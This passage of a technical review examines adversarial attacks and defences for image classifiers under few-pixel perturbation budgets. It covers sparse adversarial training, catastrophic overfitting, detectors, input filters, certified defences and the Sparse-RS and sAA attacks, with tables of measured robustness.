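| CIFAR-10, 15 pixels | 83.7 / 5.6 | 90.5 / 7.1 | 80.9 / 37.6 | 90.3 / 63.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 77.5 / 2.4 | 90.0 / 4.5 | 84.5 / 36.2 | 89.8 / 61.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 66.1 / 6.5 | 70.7 / 10.2 | 67.0 / 41.6 | 70.9 / 50.2 |
| ImageNet-100, 200 pixels | 76.0 / 1.8 | – | 86.2 / 61.2 | – |
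| Traffic signs, 600 pixels | 99.8 / 0.0 | – | 99.8 / 85.4 | – |

At 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, the sTRADES network keeps 61.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 16.9% for the best network trained for another norm. Its clean accuracy is about four points lower than the undefended network's. The accuracies under attack depend almost entirely on Sparse-RS, since sPGD alone leaves 75.3% of images correctly classified on the sAT network and 81.7% on the sTRADES network.

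sTRADES beats sAT on both clean and robust accuracy wherever Zhong and Liu tested the two. They also describe sAT training as relatively unstable, which may be why the network trained for 15 pixels has a lower clean accuracy than the one trained for 20. A second run of sAT could give noticeably different figures.

### Why training on a weak attack fails

The PGD0-trained networks are much more accurate under PGD0 than under sAA. At 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, the undefended network keeps 0.4% accuracy under PGD0. Training with PGD0 raises this to 56.0%, or 61.1% with the TRADES loss. Under sAA, the same two trained networks keep only 2.4% and 4.5%, less than the 5.3% of the $\ell_\infty$-trained GD network, which was not trained against few-pixel perturbations.

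PGD0 tends to keep the pixels it selects early, so training corrects the network's response to those pixels but not to other combinations. Training can also lower the loss by changing the gradients so that PGD0 selects harmless pixels. Running the attack for longer does not reveal the problem, since Zhong and Liu's PGD0 evaluation already used 300 iterations instead of the default 20.

The larger training budget explains only part of the improvement with sPGD. Even when the training budget equals the test budget of 20 pixels, sTRADES reaches 34.0% robust accuracy, compared with 4.5% for TRADES with PGD0.

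### Patches, rows and other norms

Zhong and Liu also attacked the trained networks with the structured version of sPGD. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under the projected variant. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained with sTRADES and the ImageNet-100 networks with sAT.

| Allowed change | Most pixels changed | Trained on scattered pixels | Trained on the same shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one row | 32 | 54.6 | 77.3 |
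| CIFAR-10, two 3×3 patches | 18 | 46.9 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one 5×5 patch | 25 | 26.7 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-100, one row | 224 | 65.8 | 76.6 |
| ImageNet-100, two 10×10 patches | 200 | 10.6 | 35.8 |
| ImageNet-100, one 14×14 patch | 196 | 15.4 | 41.2 |

Some of these results contradict the robust accuracies in the previous table. Two 3 by 3 patches change at most 18 pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 20 scattered pixels could make exactly the same change. Robust accuracy at 20 pixels therefore can't be higher than 46.9%, although sAA measured 61.7%. On ImageNet-100, two 10 by 10 patches fit within the budget of 200 pixels, so the true figure is at most 10.6% instead of 61.2%. (This assumes that both tests used the same networks, as their identical clean accuracies suggest.)

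All these patches fit within the training budgets of 120 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,200 on ImageNet-100, although Zhong and Liu take the patch results as a sign that adversarially trained networks are weak against unseen types of perturbation. Presumably sPGD rarely produces a compact patch when it chooses pixels individually, so the network seldom trains on one, and sAA likewise seldom tests one. An evaluation of a pixel budget should also include patches that fit inside it. Zhong and Liu did not run patch attacks on networks trained for other norms, so it isn't clear how much of the lead of sAT and sTRADES would remain under such attacks.

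Training on the same shape of perturbation as the attack helps considerably, and a larger budget during training also helps. For 3 by 3 patches, training with more patches of the same size gave 72.3% accuracy under sAA, compared with 67.9% for training with larger patches.

Zhong and Liu don't report how well sAT or sTRADES networks withstand $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. We can calculate what to expect for a linear model, but real networks would need a direct test. If the worst possible change to 20 pixels exactly cancels the linear model's margin, the model is also safe under the usual $\ell_1$ budget of 12 and $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. An $\ell_\infty$ shift of 8/255, however, could move the score by up to 1.6 times the margin. This worst case occurs when the weights on all 3,072 colour values are equal in size. The absolute weights on the 60 colour values in 20 pixels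 then add up to one margin, so all 3,072 add up to 51.2 margins, and 51.2 × 8/255 is about 1.6.

### One attack step and catastrophic overfitting

Twenty attack iterations per batch make training slow. On one Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada graphics card, sTRADES took five and a half hours on CIFAR-10 and about 15 days on ImageNet-100. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single iteration instead. Robust accuracy at 20 pixels fell from 61.7% to 31.0% with sTRADES and from 36.2% to zero with sAT.

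The sAT result is a case of catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the fast attack used in training but not stronger attacks. With $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ budgets, the network usually changes suddenly, becoming perfectly robust to the one-step attack and losing all robustness to multi-step attacks within a few batches. With pixel budgets, Zhong and colleagues instead saw clean accuracy rise and fall repeatedly throughout training.

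After one-step sAT with a training budget of 20, the network was more accurate on images with a one-step perturbation (90.4%) than on clean images (77.5%). This is probably because the attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the changed pixels can reveal the label.

### Wrong pixels, not wrong colours

For dense perturbations, earlier research attributed catastrophic overfitting to the wrong step size. The one-step attack always moves the full distance, and the network becomes vulnerable to smaller perturbations in the same direction. To test whether this also explains catastrophic overfitting with sparse perturbations, Zhong and colleagues scaled the one-step perturbations down. Accuracy fell no lower than 69.1%, at a fifth of the full strength, whereas sAA reduced it to zero. Hardly any of the errors that sAA finds lie on the straight line between the clean image and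 the one-step perturbation.

They conclude that one-step sPGD chooses the wrong pixels. The attack starts from random colours and priorities and updates both once using a single gradient, so its choice of pixels relies on one linear estimate made with mostly arbitrary colours. Training lowers the loss for those pixels, but sAA then finds combinations that the one-step attack missed.

Two further observations support this explanation. The perturbations from one-step sPGD and from sAA share almost no pixels. ATTA and GradAlign, two methods that help against catastrophic overfitting with dense perturbations, leave robust accuracy at zero here. The lack of shared pixels is the weaker evidence, because many different sets of 20 pixels may fool the same network, so two successful attacks might also share few pixels. The scaling test doesn't fully rule out bad colours either, because it moves all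 the colours together towards the original image and never tries a different colour in the same pixel.

A larger training budget makes the one-step attack more likely to hit the pixels that matter, but it also makes training less stable. With a budget of 120 pixels, one-step sAT produced a network with only 32.5% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was still zero.

### A rougher loss surface

Zhong and colleagues argue that pixel budgets also make the training loss less smooth as a function of the weights. This loss is computed at the worst perturbation within the budget, and a small change in the weights can make a different set of pixels the worst one. The perturbation then jumps to the new set, and the gradient that training follows can change abruptly.

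They express this as a bound. For two sets of weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, with worst perturbations $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta L_k(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta L_k(\theta_2)\| \le A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + 4C,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ limit how fast the network's scores and their gradients can change. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second need not. Its size depends on how far apart two allowed perturbations can be. At the CIFAR-10 training budgets that the paper compares, the largest possible $\ell_2$ distance is 26.8 for 120 changed pixels, 6.9 for an $\ell_1$ budget of 24, 3.5 for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 1 for an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5.

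The bound allows a rough surface but doesn't prove that there is one. It is also loose, because the term $4C$ remains even when the weights and the perturbations are identical. Zhong and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive. They compared the weight gradients from a one-step attack with those from a much longer attack. The average distance between them was 15.8 when the attacker could change one pixel, and below 0.001 for the other three norms. The largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, were also higher for the one-pixel budget than for the other norms.

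The bound can't explain the one-pixel result by itself, because two perturbations that each change one pixel are at most 2.4 apart, less than the maximum for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets. In this comparison, only the networks trained on few-pixel perturbations had overfitted catastrophically, so the rough surface may be partly a result of the overfitting and not its cause. Zhong and colleagues say that the rough surface aggravates the overfitting, but elsewhere they more cautiously call the link a strong correlation.

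A test with 20 attack iterations supports the link, though it doesn't show which causes which. sAT normally stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it, which keeps the training gradients from growing too large. When Zhong and colleagues removed this rule, even the 20-iteration version overfitted catastrophically with a training budget of 40 pixels, and training diverged with a budget of 120.

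### What soft labels and the trade-off loss change

Soft labels limit how quickly the loss can change with the network's weights. For a small change in the weights, the limit is proportional to the total share of the label on classes whose predicted probability rises. An ordinary label puts its full share on one class, so this total can be 1. A soft label gives every class a share, and the predicted probabilities can't all rise because they add up to 1, so the total is always below 1. For example, if a label gives three classes shares of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, and only the first class's probability rises, the total is 0.8.

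Zhong and colleagues get their soft labels partly from self-adaptive training, an existing method. In the second half of training, each update sets an image's label to 90% of its previous label plus 10% of the network's latest prediction. If the network keeps assigning the correct class a probability of 0.6, the label's value for that class falls from 1 to 0.96 after one update and to 0.74 after ten. The method also reduces the influence of images with uncertain labels on the loss.

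The trade-off loss mixes the clean and perturbed losses:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \alpha \max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The clean image stays the same when the weights change, so its share of the loss doesn't change abruptly. With the paper's value of $\alpha = 0.75$, the term that depends on the distance between perturbations shrinks by a quarter. The TRADES loss includes the clean loss and also uses the clean prediction as a soft label.

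The table shows robust accuracy (%) at 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 after one-step training. "Random noise" means changing pixels at random before the attack starts, up to twice the attack's pixel budget. The last two columns differ in whether the training attack raises the cross-entropy or the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

| Added to one-step training | sAT | Trade-off loss | sTRADES, cross-entropy attack | sTRADES, KL attack |
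|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 2.6 | 31.0 | 55.4 |
| Random noise | 0.3 | 17.5 | 46.9 | 55.9 |
| Self-adaptive labels | 29.3 | 30.3 | 61.4 | 59.4 |
| Both | 43.8 | 39.2 | 63.0 | 62.6 |

Soft labels clearly contribute more than the trade-off loss, which helps little on its own and makes the result worse when both additions are already in place. The smoothness argument doesn't fully explain why soft labels work. The theorem about soft labels also covers label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small fixed weight, but label smoothing left robust accuracy at zero. Labels that come from the network's own predictions seem to help in a way the theorem doesn't explain.

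### Fast-LS-ℓ0 compared with twenty attack steps

Zhong and colleagues call the combination of one-step sTRADES, self-adaptive labels and random noise Fast-LS-$\ell_0$. The next table compares its cross-entropy version with two versions of 20-step sTRADES, the original and one that adds self-adaptive labels and random noise. Accuracies are in percent.

| Test | Training method | Clean | sAA | Time |
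|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 pixels | 20-step sTRADES | 89.8 | 61.7 | 5 h 30 min |
| | 20-step sTRADES with additions | 82.2 | 65.5 | 5 h 22 min |
| | Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ | 82.5 | 63.0 | 50 min |
| CIFAR-100, 10 pixels | 20-step sTRADES | 70.9 | 50.2 | 5 h 10 min |
| | 20-step sTRADES with additions | 63.8 | 55.3 | 5 h 40 min |
| | Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ | 65.3 | 52.2 | 1 h 5 min |
| Traffic signs at 32×32, 12 pixels | 20-step sTRADES | 97.8 | 67.4 | 1 h 6 min |
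| | 20-step sTRADES with additions | 95.6 | 75.2 | 1 h 7 min |
| | Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ | 97.8 | 63.2 | 7 min |

On CIFAR-10, one-step training came within 2.5 points of the best 20-step result in less than a sixth of the time. The gap is larger than the variation between training runs, about 0.7 points over three runs of each method. On ImageNet-100, one-step training took 44 hours instead of 360.

The gap is larger on traffic signs, at 12 points, or 14 when Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ is compared with 20-step sAT plus the two additions, which reached 77.6%. The additions also lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ has 1.3 points more robust accuracy than the original 20-step sTRADES but 7.3 points less clean accuracy. Someone who can run the longer training may well prefer the original.

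Of the other one-step methods compared, AdvLC came closest to Fast-LS-$\ell_0$, with 59.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 63.0%. Adding adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training, raised Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ to 65.2%, but Zhong and colleagues left it out because of the extra computation.

The architecture can matter more than either. With Fast-LS-$\ell_0$ at 20 pixels, a small ConvNeXt (a modern convolutional network) kept 78.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.0% for the PreActResNet-18 used elsewhere and 58.9% for a small Swin transformer. One-step sTRADES without the additions gave the ConvNeXt 71.0%. Zhong and colleagues don't give clean accuracies for this comparison, so part of the ConvNeXt's lead may come from higher clean accuracy. They also leave patches to future work, so these networks may be vulnerable to them, like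 those trained with sAT and sTRADES.

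## Defences that detect, filter or certify

Adversarial training with sPGD requires attacking every batch of training images, and the resulting networks remain weak against compact patches. A defender can instead look for signs of an attack in the input images, filter the images before classification, or prove that no change to a few pixels can alter the prediction. Most of these defences have been tested less rigorously than the adversarially trained networks.

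### Detecting attacks in batches of images

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests images in batches. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images and checks whether a new batch could plausibly come from the same source. The test compares the images' features, which are the values in the classifier's last layer before the scores.

USAD combines two statistics. The variance discrepancy compares how widely the features are spread in the reference set $X$ and the new batch $Y$:

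$$V(Z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(z_i) - h(z_j)\|_2^2}{b^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{VD} = \left(V(X) - V(Y)\right)^2.$$

Here $h(z_i)$ stands for the features of image $i$, $n$ for the number of images in the set, and $b$ for a scale. The exponential measures similarity, from 1 for identical features down to almost 0 for distant ones. If the average similarity is 0.40 in the reference set and 0.55 in the new batch, the spreads are 0.60 and 0.45, and VD is 0.0225.

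The perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures how sensitive an image's features are to noise. The defender adds faint random noise to each image 200 times and records how the features vary. Adversarial examples often lie close to the decision boundary, where noise tends to disturb the features more.

The defender tests whether the combined statistic is unusually large by pooling the two sets, splitting the pool at random 100 times and recomputing the statistic for each split. The defender flags the new batch if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed values. When the new batch is clean, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so the false alarm rate is at most 5%.

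Zhou and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 against sPGD with budgets of 10, 20, 50 and 100 pixels. Each batch contained 50 adversarial images, all of which fooled the classifier. Detection power, the share of attacked batches that the detector flagged, was 1.000 at every budget, both for USAD and for VD alone. The attacker did not try to evade the detector.

They tested an attacker who knows the detector, but only with dense PGD at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. This attack raises the classification loss while lowering the detection statistic. The table shows detection power on CIFAR-10.

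| Statistic | 10 images, ordinary PGD | 10 images, adaptive PGD | 50 images, ordinary PGD | 50 images, adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCD | 0.486 | 0.388 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| VD | 1.000 | 0.186 | 1.000 | 0.614 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

VD is much easier to evade than its results against ordinary PGD suggest, so its perfect score against ordinary sPGD is weak evidence of how it would perform against an sPGD attacker who also tries to lower VD. The adaptive attack could probably be stronger, because its objective sums the classification loss over all images and subtracts VD only once, with no weight to balance the two. VD is at most 1 and the summed loss can be far larger, so once the classifier errs, reducing VD adds little to the objective.

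An attacker can also hide a few adversarial images among clean ones. The next table gives USAD's detection power against dense PGD at 8/255, with 100 reference images.

| Adversarial share of the batch | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.889 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.319 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.094 | 0.111 |

When 2% of images are adversarial, a batch of 50 contains one, and USAD flags it no more often than a clean batch. Enlarging the batch helps little because the reference set stays the same size. For $n$ reference images and $m$ new ones, the effective sample size is $nm/(n+m)$, which rises only from 33 to 91 as the batch grows from 50 to 1,000. Detecting half the adversarial share requires about four times the effective sample size, so the defender would also need many more reference images. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test with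 sPGD.

A correct alarm doesn't identify which images in the batch are adversarial. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the images by their contribution to the statistic, but the limit on false alarms applies only to whole batches. Harmless differences can also trigger the alarm. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean test images, each statistic flagged fewer than 10% of batches, though the intended rate was 5%.

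### Dropping the extreme terms of a sum

*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (Beliaev, Delgosha and colleagues, 2024) limits the damage from changed inputs instead of trying to detect them. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. The paper's truncated version sorts the products, drops the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest, and adds up the rest.

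Suppose nine inputs give the products 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, which add up to 4.7. With $k = 1$, the truncated sum leaves out 0.2 and 0.9 and comes to 3.6. An attacker changes one input so that its product goes from 0.9 to −20. The ordinary sum falls to −16.2. The truncated sum leaves out −20 and 0.7 and comes to 3.1, and no change to a single input can push it lower.

Changing $k$ inputs moves the truncated sum by at most the total of the $k$ largest products minus the total of the $k$ smallest, with both totals taken over unchanged inputs only. This holds even if the attacker knows the weights. The budget $k$ counts input values, and a colour pixel has three, so protection against 12 changed colour pixels requires $k = 36$.

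Truncation helps less when inputs have a limited range. If every weight in the example is 1 and every input must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can lower the ordinary sum by only 0.9 and the truncated sum by 0.5. Beliaev and colleagues make a similar point about MNIST, where many pixels are already black or white and a changed pixel rarely stands out.

They also prove that truncation is close to optimal in a simple model with two classes and Gaussian noise. As the number of inputs $d$ grows, the best truncated linear classifier tolerates nearly as large a budget as the best classifier of any kind. The theorem compares budgets only as powers of $d$, so it does not distinguish $\sqrt{d}$ from $10\sqrt{d}$.

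For neural networks, Beliaev and colleagues put the truncation before the first layer. They set the extreme products to zero and pass on the others without adding them up. If the attacker changes at most $k$ inputs, every product that remains lies within the range of the unchanged ones. (A changed product above that range could remain only if $k$ other changed products were larger, which would require $k + 1$ changes.) But the attacker can still choose values within the range, and later layers may be very sensitive to them, so the bound for the linear sum doesn't apply to the network's prediction.

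In the experiments, truncation worked best when combined with adversarial training against Sparse-RS. With a budget of 12 pixels, 10,000 queries and five restarts, Sparse-RS left the best truncated network with 50% robust accuracy on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. These figures come from 100 images per dataset, so sampling error could shift the CIFAR-10 result by about nine points either way. Truncation adds less than 25% to the time for a forward pass.

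Another experiment shows that these attacks missed adversarial examples. Beliaev and colleagues let Sparse-RS set pixels anywhere from −50 to 50 instead of from 0 to 1. Networks without truncation failed on all 100 images after Sparse-RS changed a few pixels. But the networks with $k = 50$ had higher measured robust accuracy than under the normal colour range. Their true robust accuracy can't have risen, since the wider range includes every perturbation that the normal one allows. Beliaev and colleagues explain that the larger space is harder to search. The accuracy measured in the wider range is therefore too high.

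Truncated networks have been tested against two black-box attacks, Sparse-RS and the Pointwise attack, which adds random black and white pixels and then restores as many as it can. Beliaev and colleagues did not test any gradient attack or design an adaptive attack. They doubt that adaptive attacks would add much, but acknowledge that an attacker who knows the weights could change inputs without triggering the truncation. A white-box test with sPGD would be more convincing, especially since sPGD beats Sparse-RS on many of the networks trained for other norms.

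### A filter modelled on the retina

The Sparse-RS attacks on truncated networks queried the model with the truncation in place. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead computed their main attacks without the defence.

Their G-filter simulates a grid of light-sensitive cells, one per pixel. Electrical connections called gap junctions link neighbouring cells, so the voltage $V_i$ of a cell follows

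$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -g_L(V_i - E_L) + \sum_j g(V_j - V_i) + I_i,$$

where $I_i$ is the current from the pixel and $j$ runs over the neighbours. The first term on the right pulls the voltage towards a resting value $E_L$. The sum pulls it towards the neighbours' voltages, which smooths the image. After 300 simulated milliseconds, the filter passes each cell's peak voltage to an ordinary network, scaled to the normal pixel range.

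Yue and colleagues trained three networks on filtered greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They attacked the networks with unfiltered images, then filtered the resulting adversarial images and measured accuracy. Under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.03, accuracy was between 43.6% and 68.4%. Adding random black and white pixels during training raised it to between 69.1% and 85.0%.

After that training, two of the three networks were more accurate under PGD than under FGSM, even though PGD took 30 steps and had twice the $\ell_\infty$ limit. The ResNet-50 was 83.1% accurate under PGD and 75.7% under FGSM. PGD's gradients ignored the filter, so it was not attacking the whole model, which makes this result less surprising. The same problem affects the finding that DeepFool needed more than ten times as many iterations against the filter, because DeepFool also computed its steps without the filter.

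Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a recurrent network with 600 time steps, so that gradients could pass through it. The filter no longer gave any robustness against FGSM and PGD. The researchers conclude that it probably masks the true gradient, and add that the brain sends no signals back to the retina. An attacker with access to the model, however, can send gradients back through the filter.

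They did not test any sparse attack. The random black and white pixels added in training resemble few-pixel changes, but an attacker would choose the most harmful positions and colours. Smoothing also spreads a changed pixel into its neighbours instead of removing it, so there is little reason to expect the filter to stop sPGD.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate of radius $k$ guarantees that the prediction for an image stays the same whichever $k$ pixels an attacker changes and whatever the new colours, even if the attack has not been invented yet. Certified accuracy at $k$ is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies for at least $k$ pixels. The true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

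The simplest proof uses a vote. Divide the pixels into separate groups and train one model on each group, so that every pixel reaches only one model. Each model votes for a class. An attacker who changes $k$ pixels can affect at most $k$ models. Each affected model can take one vote from the winning class and give it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. The prediction is therefore safe if

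$$n_1 - n_2 > 2k,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which can be divided among 49 models with 16 pixels each. Suppose 33 models vote for "7", 12 for "1" and 4 for other digits. The lead is 21 votes, so the prediction is certified against changes to any 10 pixels. Even if 10 models switch from "7" to "1", "7" still wins by 23 votes to 22. Using more models would give more votes, but each model would have fewer pixels and make more mistakes.

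*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022) uses this kind of vote for images and can certify against changes to either whole pixels or single colour values. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks* (2023) develops a similar method called feature partition aggregation. The paper also considers overlapping groups, which give each model more information but let one changed pixel affect several votes.

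### Certified radii and measured robustness

Randomized ablation, which Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, introduced, replaces the fixed groups with random ones. A single model classifies many copies of the image, each with most pixels hidden, and the most common answer wins. If each copy keeps $s$ of $d$ pixels, the chance that it includes at least one of $k$ changed pixels is

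$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-k}{s} \Big/ \binom{d}{s}.$$

The attack can change a class's expected share of the vote by at most $\Delta$, so the prediction is safe if the winning class's share exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2} + \Delta$. With 45 of 784 pixels visible and 8 changed, $\Delta$ is 0.38, and the winning class needs more than 88% of the vote. The defender estimates this share from a finite number of copies, so the certificate holds only with high probability.

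The table compares the median number of pixels that Levine and Feizi could certify with the median robustness measured under attack.

| Defence | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with random noise, certified | 4 | 1 |
| Randomized ablation, certified | 8 | 16 |
| Randomized ablation, under attack | 31 | – |
| Previous best defence, under attack | 22 | – |

On MNIST, certified accuracy is about 50% at 8 pixels, while measured robust accuracy doesn't fall to about 50% until around 31, so the true median robustness lies somewhere between the two. The measured figure is almost four times the certified one. Levine and Feizi nevertheless call the certificate tight, because 8 pixels is comparable to the measured robustness of other, undefended MNIST networks. The defence also lowers clean accuracy by about 2.3%.

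On ImageNet, 16 pixels is less than a tenth of the 200 that Zhong and Liu allow on ImageNet-100. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from Zhong and colleagues keep between 61% and 66% accuracy when sAA can change 20 pixels, but this accuracy is not certified.

Levine and Feizi's measurements predate sPGD, and randomized ablation takes a lot of computation to attack because each prediction uses 10,000 copies of the image. When Beliaev and colleagues tried the published MNIST model, the Pointwise attack took 35 hours on one image. The published CIFAR-10 model needed more than 40 GB of graphics memory to classify one image, so they left the method out of their comparison. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* doesn't test randomized ablation either, because none of the networks it attacks with sPGD and GRS has a detector, an input filter or a certificate.

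Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, present Box-NN, a classifier that relies on the idea that natural images of a class occupy a small part of the input space. It does not use a vote. They report better certified robustness than earlier methods on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images.

A simplified example shows why boxes suit a pixel budget. Suppose each class has a box that sets an allowed range for every pixel, and the classifier picks the class with the fewest pixels out of range. If an image has 3 pixels out of range for "7" and at least 15 for every other digit, changing five pixels can raise the count for "7" to at most 8 and lower the count for any other digit to at least 10. The prediction stays "7", and the calculation needs only one pass over the image. Larger photographs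 are harder because the same object can appear in many positions and colours.

### Certifying an existing network

Voting and Box-NN require a specially designed classifier. A verifier instead tries to prove that an ordinary trained network is robust around a given image. Checking every choice of pixels separately would take far too long, as it would in an exhaustive attack.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reduces the number of checks by grouping the possible sets of attacked pixels into larger blocks. For an image with six pixels and a budget of two, the blocks {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {3, 4, 5, 6} together contain all 15 pairs. If the verifier proves for each block that no change to its four pixels alters the prediction, those three proofs cover every two-pixel attack.

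Larger blocks mean fewer proofs, but each proof is harder because it must cover changes to more pixels than the attacker can alter. A failed proof doesn't mean an adversarial example exists, and proofs for smaller blocks may still succeed. An earlier verifier, Calzone, used blocks of equal size. The 2024 paper's verifier, CoVerD, allows different sizes and predicts, before building a set of blocks, how long that set would take to check.

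*FocusBranch* (2026), the newest work on $\ell_0$ certificates covered here, describes an extension of CoVerD that considers only changes within the pixel budget, even in a large block. This makes each proof easier while still covering every attack the certificate must cover. FocusBranch itself replaces the fixed starting set of blocks with a search tree that divides the possible pixel choices into progressively smaller cases.

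## Checking whether a defence is robust or only misleads the gradient

Few defended networks come with a certificate of robustness. For the rest, the evidence is that attacks fail, but an attack can fail either because no error exists within the budget or because the attack searched badly. Networks trained on sPGD perturbations show how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. In a conference poster, Zhong and colleagues report that when 20 pixels can be changed, their sAT network keeps 75.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under projected sPGD, 75.3% under unprojected sPGD, and only 36.2% under Sparse-RS. The corresponding figures for sTRADES are 84.6%, 81.7% and 61.8%.

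The disagreement appeared again when *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* repeated the attacks on 2,000 test images. The attacks left 75.4%, 75.0% and 35.2% of images unbroken for sAT, and 84.0%, 80.5% and 61.4% for sTRADES. Sparse-RS uses only the network's scores, and a full run takes about a third of the computation of an sPGD run, yet on sAT it leaves fewer than half as many images unbroken. Each of its successes is a real error, so the lower figure is the more accurate measure of robustness.

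### Why sPGD misses errors that exist

Zhong and Liu blame the non-convex pixel budget, because projecting onto it often moves the perturbation far from the gradient direction. But sPGD uses the same projection on every network, and it beats Sparse-RS on those trained against $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ perturbations. Something about sAT and sTRADES must therefore make the problem worse.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested single pixels partway through a search, and the results suggest that the gradients on sAT and sTRADES are misleading. The rank correlation between the gains predicted from the gradient and the actual gains was 0.11 to 0.28 on the nine RobustBench networks, but −0.24 on sAT and −0.17 on sTRADES. On those two, pixels that the gradient ranked highly tended to help less than the others. The colour favoured by the gradient was the best of the eight extreme colours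 in 13% of cases on sAT and 11% on sTRADES, about the same as choosing at random.

These figures cover only images for which the search had not yet found an adversarial example, so they describe the harder cases. Training against sPGD is a plausible cause of the reversal, as it was with PGD0.

A misleading gradient weakens sPGD so much because sPGD keeps every update, even one that makes the attack less successful. In the paper's simple model of this, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attack needs ten of them among the 20 it chooses. If the gradient carries no information and the attack accepts every new set of pixels, each set has at most a one in 70 million chance of success. A random search succeeds after about 300 steps on average if it swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only the swaps that help.

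### Sparse-RS step by step

Sparse-RS is a search of this second kind. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, describe the version for pixel budgets as follows:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random and give each one a random extreme colour, in which every channel is 0 or 1.
2. Pick some of these pixels to reset to their original colours, and pick the same number of unchanged pixels to replace them.
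3. Give each new pixel a random extreme colour, and leave the other changed pixels as they are.
4. Run the classifier on the new image. If the margin is lower than before, keep the new image. Otherwise, go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the classifier errs or the attack reaches its query limit.

The search swaps fewer pixels at a time as it runs. With the settings sAA uses on robust networks, a search with a budget of 20 starts by swapping 16 pixels at a time and ends by swapping one. These settings also replace the margin with the cross-entropy loss.

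Sparse-RS can solve the two-pixel example in which PGD0 got stuck. Suppose it has turned pixel A white, which raises the loss by 0.3. The next proposal resets A and turns B either white or black. White raises the loss by 1.0, so the attack keeps it. Black raises the loss by only 0.2, so the attack returns to A and tries again. Sparse-RS tests the complete change, so it can find B even though B's effect builds up slowly.

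Random search is practical because an attack rarely needs the best possible pixels. For a linear model with $d$ inputs that are each 0 or 1, Croce and colleagues calculate how many queries it takes to find $k$ inputs that all belong to the $m$ most useful ones, swapping one at a time:

$$\mathbb{E}[t_k] = k\,(d-k)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{j\,(m-k+j)}.$$

With 1,000 inputs and a budget of ten, finding the ten best takes about 15,300 queries, while measuring each input separately takes about 1,000. But finding any ten of the best 100 takes only about 310. Real networks are not linear, but they can be just as easy to search. When Sparse-RS could change 150 pixels, it fooled an undefended ImageNet VGG-16 on every image, with a median of 25 queries.

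### How sAA combines the attacks

AutoAttack, the standard sequence for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ budgets, follows its gradient attacks with Square, a random search that changes square regions of the image. sAA does the same for pixel budgets, running unprojected sPGD, projected sPGD and Sparse-RS in that order, with up to 10,000 iterations each. Each attack receives only the images that the network still classifies correctly after the previous attacks.

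The next table follows 1,000 CIFAR-10 images through the sequence at a budget of 20 pixels. Its counts are scaled from the percentages in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, except in the first row, which uses Zhong and Liu's clean accuracies. GD is an $\ell_\infty$-trained network, and PORT here is the $\ell_2$-trained version.

| Images still classified correctly | sAT | GD | PORT |
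|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 845 | 874 | 898 |
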